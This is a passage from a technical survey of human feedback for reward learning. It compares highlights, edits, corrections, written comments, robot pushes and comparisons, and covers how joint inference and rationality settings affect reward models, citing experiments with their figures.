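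The paper's strongest result came from using the model's predicted overall plausibility scores, rather than its heatmaps, to choose good images for retraining an image generator. People judged the new version's images more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. Learning to predict the heatmaps may have improved the model's scores. The team also used the heatmaps to guide software that repainted flawed regions, but the paper illustrates this with examples instead of measuring it. The paper leaves using heatmaps as a reward to future work.

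Later, *RPO* (2025) translated heatmaps into words. An AI model takes the image and a heatmap of the mismatched areas, and writes two or three instructions for editing those areas, each at most eight words long, such as "Change the red dog to yellow".

With agents, people often use marks differently, to show what matters for a decision. In Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, people watched an agent play a simple taxi game and four Atari games, judged individual actions as good or bad, and marked the relevant objects. If a car should brake, for example, the person would mark the stop sign. An object detector followed the objects from frame to frame, so people didn't have to keep drawing boxes.

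Each good or bad judgement adjusted the agent's estimate of how valuable the action was. The software also made copies of each frame with everything outside the boxes blurred, and trained the agent to value its actions the same way in the copies as in the original. This taught the agent to ignore what nobody had marked. The paper reports that this reduced the number of human judgements needed by over 30%. However, the agent may also learn to ignore anything the person forgot to mark. The boxes also show only what matters at that moment. In one example from the taxi game, everything except the taxi and the passenger is blurred, including the destination, which the agent will need later.

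Other projects tried to save people even this effort. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes training a predictor on the boxes people drew, so that an agent can receive a map of the regions that are probably important in frames nobody has marked. In *PREDILECT* (2024), people explained their choices in writing, and GPT-4 extracted highlights from the explanations. One use was to train a robot that moves among people.

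More recently, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a software-writing agent on records in which people had labelled each stretch of an agent's work, meaning everything it did in response to one request, as positive, neutral or negative. Training made the positive stretches more likely and the negative ones less likely, relative to the starting model, and taught the agent to imitate the neutral ones. This agent solved 59.8% of the problems on a public benchmark, compared with 54.2% for an agent trained to imitate every stretch. On a private benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

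Leaving the negative stretches out of the imitation data lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, so even the bad stretches contained a lot worth learning. Discarding whole failed runs didn't help significantly either. This suggests that the labels were valuable because they separated good work from bad within a run. But the Qwen Team compared the method only with forms of imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons between runs would have done as well.

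### What a mark leaves unsaid

Nearly all these projects collected something besides the mark, usually a reason for it. Wu and colleagues had workers choose a type of error, and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per mark from a list of 39.

A mark also doesn't show how bad the fault is. Translation annotators add a severity, and the standard formula counts a major error as 5, a minor one as 1 and a punctuation error as 0.1. If one reader calls the date in summary A major and the tone minor, the total is 6. A reader who calls both major gets 10 from the same two marks. People do disagree about such things. In the data from Almaghout and colleagues, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The formula in the question-answering study ignores severity, so this disagreement doesn't affect it. But getting the meeting date wrong by ten days would lower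 summary A's score as much as claiming that the bridge will stay open.

Readers can't mark an omission in the output, but when the task has a source text, they can often mark the missing information there. If summary A had left out the closure, a reader could mark the sentence in the newspaper article that reports it. Wu and colleagues had workers do this with the Wikipedia passages.

Bad sentence order doesn't occur at one place in either text, so the designer has to add a judgement of the whole summary, as with the late news in the worked example. Even then, the −0.3 doesn't identify which sentence the policy should move.

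Finally, a highlight doesn't show what should replace the marked text. Workers in the question-answering study also rewrote each answer, and the team needed those rewrites to train the reward model to detect missing information. A program measured how much of each corrected answer's content appeared in other sampled answers, then paired more complete answers with less complete ones. The team trained the model on those pairs with the same kind of loss used for ordinary comparisons.

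## Collecting and using corrections

Unlike a highlight, a correction includes replacement text. It only has to improve the output, so some faults may remain. An editor who fixes the date in summary A and rewrites the stiff fourth sentence, but leaves the closure at the end, has still made a correction.

### From an edit to a comparison

The usual training method treats the edited version as the winner of a comparison with the original and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) explain that this can work better than imitating the edited text because people often fix only part of an output. A model that imitated the edited summary would also learn to put the closure last, but the comparison doesn't reward that order because both versions have it.

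The rule doesn't show which change mattered. Suppose a simple reward model subtracts one penalty for a wrong date and another for stiff wording, and both penalties start at 0. At first, it gives the edited version a 50% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.69. Training raises the two penalties equally, since the original has both faults and the edited version has neither. Once each penalty reaches 1, the edited version leads by 2 points, its chance of winning is 88% and the loss is 0.13. But the loss would be the same if the model subtracted all 2 points for the date or all 2 for the wording.

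Like any comparison, the pair also doesn't show how much better the preferred version is, so changing "shop owners" to "shopkeepers" would count the same as correcting the date.

### Separating the changes

The simplest remedy is to ask for minimal edits. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023), a project on describing images, divides the difference between a better and a worse output into the quality people care about, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. An editor who changes only "14" to "4" removes the last two almost entirely, while one who rewrites the whole summary in their own style leaves nearly as many possible explanations for why the new version is better as a comparison with summary B would.

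A designer can also split an edit into pairs that differ in one change. Summary A would then lose once to a copy with the right date and once to a copy with a plainer fourth sentence, so each pair affects only one penalty. Software can do the splitting, so the editor has no extra work. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an *atomic edit* as the smallest change that serves a single purpose, and uses a language model to find such edits in revised medical summaries and undo the unsuitable ones. Splitting assumes that each change is an improvement by itself, which fails when two changes depend on each other. It also doesn't show how large each improvement is. With one more click, someone could compare the two half-corrected copies to find out whether the date matters more than the tone.

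Yu and colleagues instead give the changed words more weight. They use a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that scores each version like this:

score = (Σ ln p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ ln p(changed tokens)) / (number unchanged + γ · number changed)

Here p is the probability the policy assigns to a token, and γ is 5, so a changed token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. In the edited summary, the date is one changed word and the new fourth sentence is 13. If each word is one token, setting γ to 5 raises the date's share of the total weight from 1% to 3% and the sentence's from 13% to 41%. The factual error still has much less influence than the tone, because the weights depend on how many words the editor changed and not on why.

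### Pushing a robot arm

With robots, a correction can be a push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had people push a robot arm while it carried a cup. The software spread each push smoothly along the planned path to estimate the path the person wanted. The reward was a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's angle and its height above the table, and each push changed the weights:

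new weights = old weights + α · (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

The constant α sets the step size. For a reward of this kind, the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights in the same direction, but its steps shrink as the model assigns a higher probability to the person's choice.

In the first study, ten people taught the arm three tasks, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop. They pushed for less time and with less force when the arm learned from their corrections than when it gave way to each push and then returned to its original plan. This shows that corrections are worth learning from, but not that they are better than other kinds of feedback.

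Someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and the formula then learns that tilting is good. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the feature that changed most. In a second study, with 12 people, this version learned more accurate weights when both the height and the angle were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, it kept the angle more accurate but learned the height less accurately. People didn't push significantly less with either version.

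The one-feature rule works only if the largest change is the one the person intended. In the edited summary, it would probably attribute the correction to the rewritten sentence and ignore the date. The rule also treats each push separately, although people may need several pushes to make one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by interpreting the pushes as a sequence.

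All this assumes that the designer has listed the right features. If distance to the goal is the only feature on the list, the software will treat a push away from the laptop as information about the goal. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) avoids the list by training a neural network to score the robot's states. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the part of the movement that the person corrected, training the network to score the corrected segment above the original and above slightly distorted copies of the correction. The comparison with distorted copies assumes that the correction is close to the best possible.

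Ten simulated people gave this system one demonstration and 19 corrections per task. It performed about as well as, or worse than, methods that had a complete list of features. When the list lacked a feature, the system generally did better than those methods, and when the list had no relevant features, it did better on all three tasks.

In another simulation, Mehta and Losey compared six corrections with six demonstrations and six preferences. The corrections brought the robot closest to the ideal movement. They think corrections beat demonstrations because the robot updated its reward model between corrections but received all the demonstrations at once. However, the simulated people knew the true reward and never pushed clumsily. The paper's study with 15 real people combined all three kinds of feedback, so it can't show how much the corrections contributed.

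### Correcting image descriptions

Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct the false parts of a model's statements about images, such as mentions of objects that weren't there. They collected about 1,400 corrected responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. They trained the policy on the corrections without a separate reward model.

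The team also trained the model on a large set of questions about images, answered by people. To measure the effect of each step, people checked 146 responses from each version of the model for false statements.

| Version | Any false statement | False statement about an object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Trained on image questions only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Image questions and corrections, no extra weight on changes | 57.5% | 21.9% |
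| Image questions and corrections, changed words weighted | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's main claim, a 34.8% reduction in false statements, is the relative fall in the last column. The corrections appear to explain all of it, since the image questions alone didn't reduce errors about objects. The rate of false statements of any kind fell by about 19 percentage points, and the image questions alone achieved half of that. The extra weight on changed words only reduced the number of responses with a false statement from 84 to 81, which could easily be chance, and errors about numbers became more common.

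The team also trained a model on 2,200 comparisons from another project instead of its own corrections. This model made false statements about as often as one trained on only 200 corrections. The form of feedback may not explain all of this impressive difference, because the two datasets came from different projects.

### Editing prose

Corrections of prose are harder to judge because there is often no fact to check. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by trained writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. These scores measure how much better the edited version is, which the training rule ignores.

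They trained reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested them on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. A small model trained only to pick the edited version was right 67.7% of the time. Training on the scores alone gave 73.4%, and training on both gave 74.3%.

Adding scores for the size of each improvement raised the unweighted average across five datasets by 6.6 percentage points, but 5.3 of those points came from one dataset with only 144 pairs of long texts. On the other four, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 points. For a larger model, adding the scores helped in some set-ups and slightly hurt in others.

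The model may also have learned a shortcut from the edits. Every training pair compared a machine-written paragraph with a version that a person had edited, so the model could do well by preferring text that sounds human. On a dataset that compared human and AI writing, the best model picked the better text 99.8% of the time, but a commercial AI detector scored 100%. When people had written both texts, the reward model's accuracy fell to 67.3%.

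Still, the model learned something about individual edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid all the edits in the test paragraphs and then restored them one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model was trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none. Training on comparisons across many paragraphs can apparently teach a model to credit individual edits, but a steady rise doesn't show that important edits earn more than trivial ones.

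The model also helped choose between drafts. It picked the best of 20 machine-edited versions of each text, and nine professional writers ranked that version against a randomly chosen edit and the first draft. The average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, where 1 is best. But on a dataset of choices by ordinary chatbot users, the same model matched their choices only 51% of the time. A reward model trained on expert edits learns what experts like, which may not be what the eventual users want.

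### Edits that people make anyway

Professional editors are expensive, but people who use AI to draft emails or write code already edit the results for their own purposes. Misra and colleagues point out that each such edit provides a text to imitate, a comparison between the original and edited versions, and an *edit distance*, which measures how much the user changed. A model can learn to predict this distance and score outputs by how little editing they would need.

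Edit distance measures how much of the text changed, not how serious the fault was. Correcting the meeting date takes one keystroke, while making the fourth sentence less stiff means retyping most of it. Misra and colleagues also work out when such edits fit the Bradley-Terry formula. This requires people to edit worse texts into better ones more often than the reverse, by a factor that grows with the difference in quality. Their experiments used simulated users, so they don't show whether real people behave this way.

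Real users' edits pose a different problem because they can add information that wasn't in the model's input. Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 AI-drafted clinical notes that clinicians had edited, and estimate that over 45% contained additions the input didn't support, such as something the clinician had observed but not recorded. Someone who attended the meeting about the bridge might add "About 200 people came" to summary A. If the article doesn't mention this, a reward model trained to prefer the edited version may learn to reward invented details.

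The team tested policies trained to imitate such edits. Because real edits are confidential, they had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written hospital summaries to match ones that clinicians had written for the same patients. Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. For one model, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The team then undid the edits that the records didn't support and trained on the rest. Nurse practitioners judged the resulting summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's for nine of ten patients. When the model was trained on all the edits instead, the untrained model's summaries were better supported for eight of the ten.

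Filtering is imperfect. The language model that sorted the edits matched the experts' judgements about 78% of the time on whether the records supported a change. It matched them only 52% of the time on whether a change reflected personal taste, and the experts were unanimous in just 64% of cases. Each expert judgement took 18 minutes on average, so checking thousands of edits by hand would be very expensive.

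### Faults that people leave alone

People stop editing when the next improvement isn't worth the effort. Losey and colleagues model this by assuming that a person is more likely to choose a path with a high reward and less likely to choose one far from the original. Their model therefore treats a correction as a good option near the original rather than the best one overall. In summary A, leaving the closure at the end would be only weak evidence that the editor liked it there.

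People may stop making corrections when an output is bad enough. In one part of Mehta and Losey's study, participants could correct a section of the robot's movement or demonstrate the whole task again. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they kept demonstrating. A user who gives up on a bad draft and writes a new one elsewhere may leave no record of the problem. Misra and colleagues count an unedited response as having an edit distance of zero, so they would treat the abandoned draft as if it had needed no changes.

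Lack of skill can do more damage than lack of effort. If an editor changes "14 May" to "5 May", the training rule teaches the reward model to prefer one wrong date to another. Some people can see a fault but can't repair it. A reader may remember that the meeting wasn't on 14 May but not when it was. Deleting the date would remove the error but might teach the reward model that summaries shouldn't include dates. A highlight labelled "wrong date" would be safer because it records only what the reader knows. A language model with access to the article could then propose "4 May", and the reader could check it against the article before it became a training pair.

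## Using several kinds of feedback for one reward model

Someone comparing two summaries might choose B over A, complain about a date in A, and then rewrite one of A's stiff sentences. All three actions come from the same preferences, so a reward model should be able to learn from them together. *Joint inference* calculates how probable each piece of feedback would be under a candidate reward function, multiplies those probabilities, and compares the product with those of other candidates.

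Suppose there are only two candidates, and they are equally likely at the start. The first mainly penalises factual errors and the second mainly rewards detail. A has more detail than B, but the reader picks B and complains about the date in A.

| | Errors matter most | Detail matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of picking B | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of complaining about the date | 0.9 | 0.3 |
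| Product | 0.3375 | 0.0375 |
| Product divided by the sum of both | 90% | 10% |

The comparison alone would have given the first candidate 75%. The likelihoods determine how much a comment counts relative to a click, so nobody has to choose the weighting. The formula from Jeon and colleagues, which treats all feedback as a choice, is one source of likelihoods. Mixing feedback without a common scale can make results worse, as Wang and colleagues found when they combined verdicts with critiques.

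### When the comment only explains the click

Multiplying is valid only if the two answers are independent given the reward. Suppose the reader clicks B by accident and the form then asks why. The reader looks for a fault in A, and the date is the easiest one to find. If people who have picked B mention the date 90% of the time under either candidate, the comment adds no evidence, and the first candidate's probability should stay at 75%.

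A designer could easily count the same click twice by multiplying the likelihoods of the click and the comment. If only people who picked B complain about the date, the complaint is three times as likely under the first candidate simply because picking B is. The error grows with more data. After three such comparisons with comments, multiplying gives the first candidate a probability of 99.9%, when the evidence justifies only 96.4%.

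In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to compare two drives by a simulated car and then name the feature that decided their choice. They treated the two answers as independent given the reward, so someone who clicks the wrong drive can still show which feature matters. The alternative is to calculate the likelihood of the second answer given the first, which avoids counting the same information twice but needs a model of how people explain their choices.

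### Asking which feature decided it

Naming the feature repairs a specific weakness of comparisons. When the edited version of summary A beats the original, the choice can't separate a candidate reward that subtracts 2 points for the wrong date from one that subtracts 2 points for stiff wording. Basu and colleagues use this formula for the second answer:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β · w_f · d_f) / (the sum of the same expression over all features)

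Here w_f is how much the feature matters and d_f is how much the two outputs differ in it. If β and both differences are 1, the answer "the date" has an 88% chance under the first candidate and a 12% chance under the second. Getting that answer once raises the first candidate's probability from 50% to 88%.

Ten students trained the simulated car twice, once with 20 plain comparisons and once with 20 that included the feature question. In ten new traffic scenes, they preferred the car trained with the feature question 74% of the time. The study used the same number of questions for both methods but didn't equalise the time they took. The feature question also offered a fixed list of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars, so it wouldn't help someone whose complaint isn't on the list.

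*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses the features people leave out of their descriptions. In a mushroom-picking game, participants chose the better of two mushrooms, said which they preferred on each feature, and described what had mattered. The method treats any feature missing from the description as irrelevant to that choice. It creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same winner. If someone mentions three of six features, swapping the other three in every combination can turn one comparison into eight.

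The study had 36 participants, 12 for each of three formats. Reward models trained on the full format were more accurate after the same number of comparisons, especially when few features mattered. The paper also reports that the full format did not take significantly longer than plain comparisons, whereas feature questions without a description did. That is odd, because the full format contained the same questions plus a description. With 12 people per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

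For the bridge summary, this way of treating unmentioned details is safer than the pragmatic rule that Sumers and colleagues tried, which would have penalised the cracked supports because the reader didn't mention them. Here, the reward model would learn only that the supports didn't decide the choice. But the extra comparisons aren't new judgements, so if the person clicks the wrong mushroom, all eight repeat the mistake. The method is also harder to use with text, as Peng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge. To swap one detail between the summaries, someone would have to move the mention of the shop owners from A to B without changing anything else.

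### From an explanation to a stretch of movement

Comparisons of long trajectories have another weakness, which is that they don't show when the good or bad behaviour happened. *PREDILECT* uses written explanations to find out:

1. A person compares two videos of a robot moving among people, and can explain the choice in writing.
2. GPT-4 reads the explanation with a list of three features: speed, distance to people and distance to the goal. It reports which ones the person mentioned, whether the person was pleased, and whether the value was high or low.
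3. A program finds the stretch of the preferred trajectory where that feature was highest or lowest.
4. Training fits the comparison as usual, but also raises the reward for stretches the person liked and lowers it for those they disliked.

For example, GPT-4 turns "moved at a slower pace" into "speed, positive, low", and the program marks the robot's slowest stretch as good. The program could mark the wrong stretch if the robot was slowest when it was stuck.

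In the test with people, two groups of 20 each made 400 choices in total, and only one group could add explanations. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. People explained 61% of the choices in which they had a preference. In two simulated tasks where a program provided the explanations, 200 comparisons with explanations worked better than 400 without.

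GPT-4 identified the right feature 86% of the time and the right sentiment 77% of the time, but it also reported features that people hadn't mentioned, with an error rate of about 12%. The team suspects that GPT-4 relied partly on the description of the robot's goal in its prompt. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a prompt that states the goal could still lead them to add features that the person didn't mention.

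In the fourth step, the designer chooses two weights that set how much the liked and disliked stretches count relative to the comparison, so this step isn't joint inference. The feedback doesn't show whether those weights are right.

### One reward model from four types of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaces such weights with a likelihood for each type of feedback. It learns from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and *stops*, in which a supervisor halts the agent. The likelihood for stops assumes that the chance of a halt rises with the agent's recent mistakes.

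With two candidate rewards, normalising takes a single division. A neural network can represent far too many reward functions to list, so MAVRL approximates the result. For each situation, its network gives an average reward and a measure of uncertainty. Training draws possible rewards from these estimates, calculates the log-likelihood of each type of feedback, and adds them, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. A penalty keeps the estimates close to a starting assumption. A second network estimates the long-run value of each action, which is needed to calculate the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops.

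MAVRL doesn't include language, highlights or corrections. It could accept any type of feedback that has a likelihood, but using comments would require an estimate of how probable a remark is under each candidate reward. In *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that this takes a model of which feature people choose to comment on. Their simulated people mentioned the feature that most needed improvement, and Hirota and colleagues later made a similar assumption about real comments.

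Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three grid worlds and three control tasks with simulated feedback. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. In the main test, the combined method received all the feedback that the single-type methods received separately, which on the grids was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops. The last two columns come from a second test in which every method received the same total number of feedback items.

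| Task | Best single type, main test | All four, main test | Best single type, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 (stops) | 100 | 62 (ratings) | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 (demonstrations) | 100 | 70 (comparisons) | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 (comparisons) | 95 | 75 (comparisons) | 46 |
| Acrobot | 100 (demonstrations) | 98 | 100 (ratings or stops) | 100 |
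| CartPole | 100 (ratings) | 100 | 100 (any) | 100 |
| LunarLander | 116 (demonstrations) | 94 | 116 (demonstrations) | 112 |

The combination's lead on the grids came largely from having more feedback. When the total amount of feedback was equal, the combination was not meaningfully better than the best single type on any task, and it was clearly worse on the grid with a trap. A well-chosen pair of feedback types could do better. Demonstrations and ratings together, for example, scored 99 on the grid with a cliff. The equal totals count a demonstration and a comparison as one item each, although a demonstration usually takes a person much longer to give.

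Joint inference did do better than averaging separately trained reward models. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used averaging for six types of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. With the larger amounts of feedback, averaging scored 55 on the grid with a cliff, 47 on the grid with a trap and 60 on LunarLander. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so a model whose scores vary widely can dominate the average.

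### One β for every channel

MAVRL has no hand-set weights between types of feedback, but its noise settings have a similar effect. A higher rationality coefficient β gives each answer more weight. Baur and colleagues simulated the feedback, so they knew the right settings. When they made the demonstrations much less reliable than the model assumed, the scores for all four types combined fell from 100 to 38 and 50 on two of the grids. Similar errors in any one of the other three types lowered the combined scores by at most 10%.

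Many projects set β to 1 for every channel. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested the effect of this assumption in grid worlds with simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops. One learner assumed a β of 1, while another first estimated β from 20 answers about known rewards. When people were unreliable, the second learned the reward much better, and nearly as well as a learner given the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

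The difference comes from how the formula treats mistakes. Suppose the true reward scores B one point above A, but the reader clicks A by accident. Under the true reward, that click has a probability of 27% if β is 1, 5% if β is 3, and about 1 in 22,000 if β is 10. When β is 10, one accidental click practically rules out the true reward until other answers contradict that click. A β that is too low only makes the learner slower to reach a conclusion.

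β can vary even within one channel. Basu and colleagues used pilot data to estimate it at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. With these values, people would choose the better of two options that differ by half a point 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. The extra question may have made people look more carefully, but the program also chose pairs that differed in fewer features, which are easier to compare.

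In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues used slippery controls to make demonstrations hard to give. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations and did not harm learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

To estimate β this way, the designer must know the right answers. For news summaries, the designer could plant factual errors, ask annotators to judge accuracy alone, and measure how often they are right with each kind of feedback. But someone who applies a given standard reliably may be less consistent about their own tastes. A well-fitted β also doesn't correct every systematic bias, and it didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. If no good estimate is available, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low value.

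### Choosing the next question

A system with a likelihood for each channel can also choose what to ask next by calculating the expected information gain of each possible question. With the two candidate rewards at even odds, the comparison would provide 0.19 bits on average. A comment would provide 0.30 bits, counting only whether the commenter complains about the date. If the comparison takes 57 seconds, asking for a comment provides more information per second as long as it takes less than about 89 seconds.

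By the same calculation, asking the reader why they picked B should add 0.24 bits of information. If the reader's explanation will only justify the choice they already made, it adds none. Treating the two answers as independent can therefore waste annotators' time as well as make the reward model overconfident.

The best type of question also depends on how reliable people are. Jeon and colleagues couldn't test this because their simulated people made no mistakes. In the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, and comparisons were better when people were unreliable, even when both types of feedback had the same β. Someone giving a demonstration chooses from every possible path, and a careless choice often reveals little about the reward. A comparison has only two options, and the program can pick two that test something useful.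 Corrections may have the same problem as demonstrations, since an editor can also choose from a huge number of possible changes.

A wrong β can therefore lead the system to ask the wrong type of question. In one test, demonstrations were almost random (β = 0.1) and comparisons were very reliable (β = 10). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both types overestimated the reliability of demonstrations and underestimated that of comparisons. Correcting β mattered especially for choosing questions. In another test, where β = 1 was too high for every type of feedback, the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers. Neither test accounted for how long each type of question takes.

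Other methods depend less on predicting the answers. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that would be most informative in the worst case. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a teacher selects informative demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

A more elaborate model of the person doesn't always lead to better questions. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, allowing the answer "I don't know" to the feature question raised the probability the learner assigned to the true reward from 0.012 to 0.016. When the learner also tried to predict those answers and avoid questions likely to produce them, the probability fell to 0.003. The team suspects that the prediction interacted badly with the learner's measure of a question's value.

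## Comparing the channels fairly

Developers want to know which kind of feedback improves a reward model most for a given annotation budget. Several experiments have compared channels directly, but in each of them something besides the channel differed.

### Six types of simulated feedback

The broadest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, covers ten simulated tasks, of which six involve locomotion, three involve driving and one involves a robot arm. Metz and colleagues did not collect feedback from people. For each task, they used the true reward and expert policies to generate 10,000 items of each type of feedback.

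| Type | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A grade from 1 to 10 for a segment of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The better of two segments, skipping pairs that were nearly equal |
| Demonstration | A segment performed by an expert policy |
| Correction | An expert's segment from the same starting point, kept only if it scored higher than the original |
| Description | The average true reward for a cluster of similar states and actions |
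| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then trained a policy with each reward model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions stayed fairly close to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons got noticeably worse.

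These "descriptions" contain no language, so their advantage is not evidence in favour of written comments. The program sorted states and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave the reward model the average true reward of each, which is close to giving it the answers. A person would have to score thousands of situations accurately to provide the same feedback, and the paper acknowledges that collecting it would be difficult. Each description also applied to a single moment, whereas a rating or comparison usually covered 50 steps, so the smaller unit may explain part of the advantage.

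The team also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single feedback type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single type, despite using six times as much feedback. Giving more weight to models that seemed more certain didn't reliably fix this, possibly because their certainty estimates were poor.

### Comments against comparisons for summaries

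The best-known experiments with written comments from real people are two studies of Reddit summaries. The first is *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), in which two of the researchers commented on 100 summaries written by a language model. The model then produced 20 revisions of each summary, and software picked the one closest in meaning to the comment. After GPT-3 was trained to imitate these revisions, a judge preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the unrevised summaries.

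With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The judge was also one of the researchers. More importantly for the choice of channel, the study didn't collect comparisons and train on them.

The second study did. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired 31 experienced annotators to work on 5,000 posts. A language model wrote three summaries of each post. One annotator chose the better of two of them, commented on the most important shortcoming of the third, and wrote an ideal summary. The team timed the annotators on a separate set of 200 posts:

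| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two summaries | 61.5 s |
| Writing a comment | 182.5 s |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 s |

Comments took 2.97 times as long as comparisons, which supports the common claim that they take about three times as long. They took only 7% less time than writing a whole new summary. The true ratio of comment time to comparison time may be higher, because the averages leave out anything under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, which probably excludes the quickest comparisons and the slowest comments. The ratio also varies a lot between tasks. In the study by He and colleagues, explaining a choice aloud took nearly five times as long as making it, while in the study by Hirota and colleagues, commenting on a robot video took less time than comparing two.

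To use the comments, the team had a language model write five revisions for each one and choose the revision that followed it best. GPT-3 then learned to imitate the chosen revisions. For the comparisons, they trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. Judges compared the results with the annotators' own summaries:

| Method, trained on 5,000 posts | Preferred to the human summary |
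|---|---|
| Model that wrote the original summaries, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 imitating the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 imitating revisions based on comments | 31.3% |
| Comments and comparisons combined | 50.8% |

Comparisons alone did better than comments alone at every amount of data tested, and they took a third of the time. But the comparison method chose from 64 summaries of each test post, while the model trained on comments wrote one, so the experiment can't separate the value of comparisons from the value of 64 attempts. The two methods also started from different language models, and nobody trained a reward model on the comments.

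The combined method's 50.8% is also hard to compare fairly, because it comes from a separate round of judging and the method used about four times as much annotator time as comparisons alone. The result does show that using both kinds of feedback can produce summaries about as good as the annotators' own.

The results also depend on who writes the comments. A model trained using 100 comments from the researchers beat the model that had written the original summaries, but one trained using 100 comments from hired annotators did worse than the original model. Scheurer and colleagues think this is because the researchers had usually said what the summary should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied.

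### Highlights against corrections for translations

An older experiment, *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), came closer to a fair test. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on German machine translations of TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences and highlighted the errors in 100 others. Correcting took about five times as long as highlighting.

The team then trained the translation model on each kind of feedback. They measured how much editing its translations would need to match a reference translation, as a percentage of the text's length. Lower scores are better.

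| Training data | Editing needed |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
| All 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 |
| All 1,042 highlighted sentences | 57.4 |
| The same sentences with random highlights | 58.1 |

With equal numbers of sentences, highlights and corrections tied on this measure. When all the highlights were compared with a fifth of the corrections, which made the effort roughly equal, highlights did better. Kreutzer and colleagues also plotted quality against total annotation time and found that highlights became more efficient after about five and a half hours, so a team with less time might have reached a different conclusion.

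The random highlights are a useful control because, without them, a reader would credit the annotators with the whole 1.2-point improvement. Random highlights contain no human judgement, yet they produced 0.5 points of that gain.

In another control, the team replaced each correction with a single number for how much of the sentence the annotator had changed, and the model improved just as much. Either the details of the corrections didn't matter here, or the test was too coarse to detect their value.

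The annotators also applied different standards in the two channels. They left 26% of sentences unmarked when highlighting but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting, although the translations were of similar quality. People who can edit freely will apparently edit sentences they would otherwise accept. All the annotators corrected before they highlighted, so practice may explain some of the fivefold difference in time.

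### Differences besides the channel

Few experiments give each channel the same amount of annotation time. At the average speeds in the 2023 summary study, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments take about 253 hours, enough time for nearly 15,000 comparisons. The simulations by Metz and colleagues also don't account for how long a person would take to give each type of feedback.

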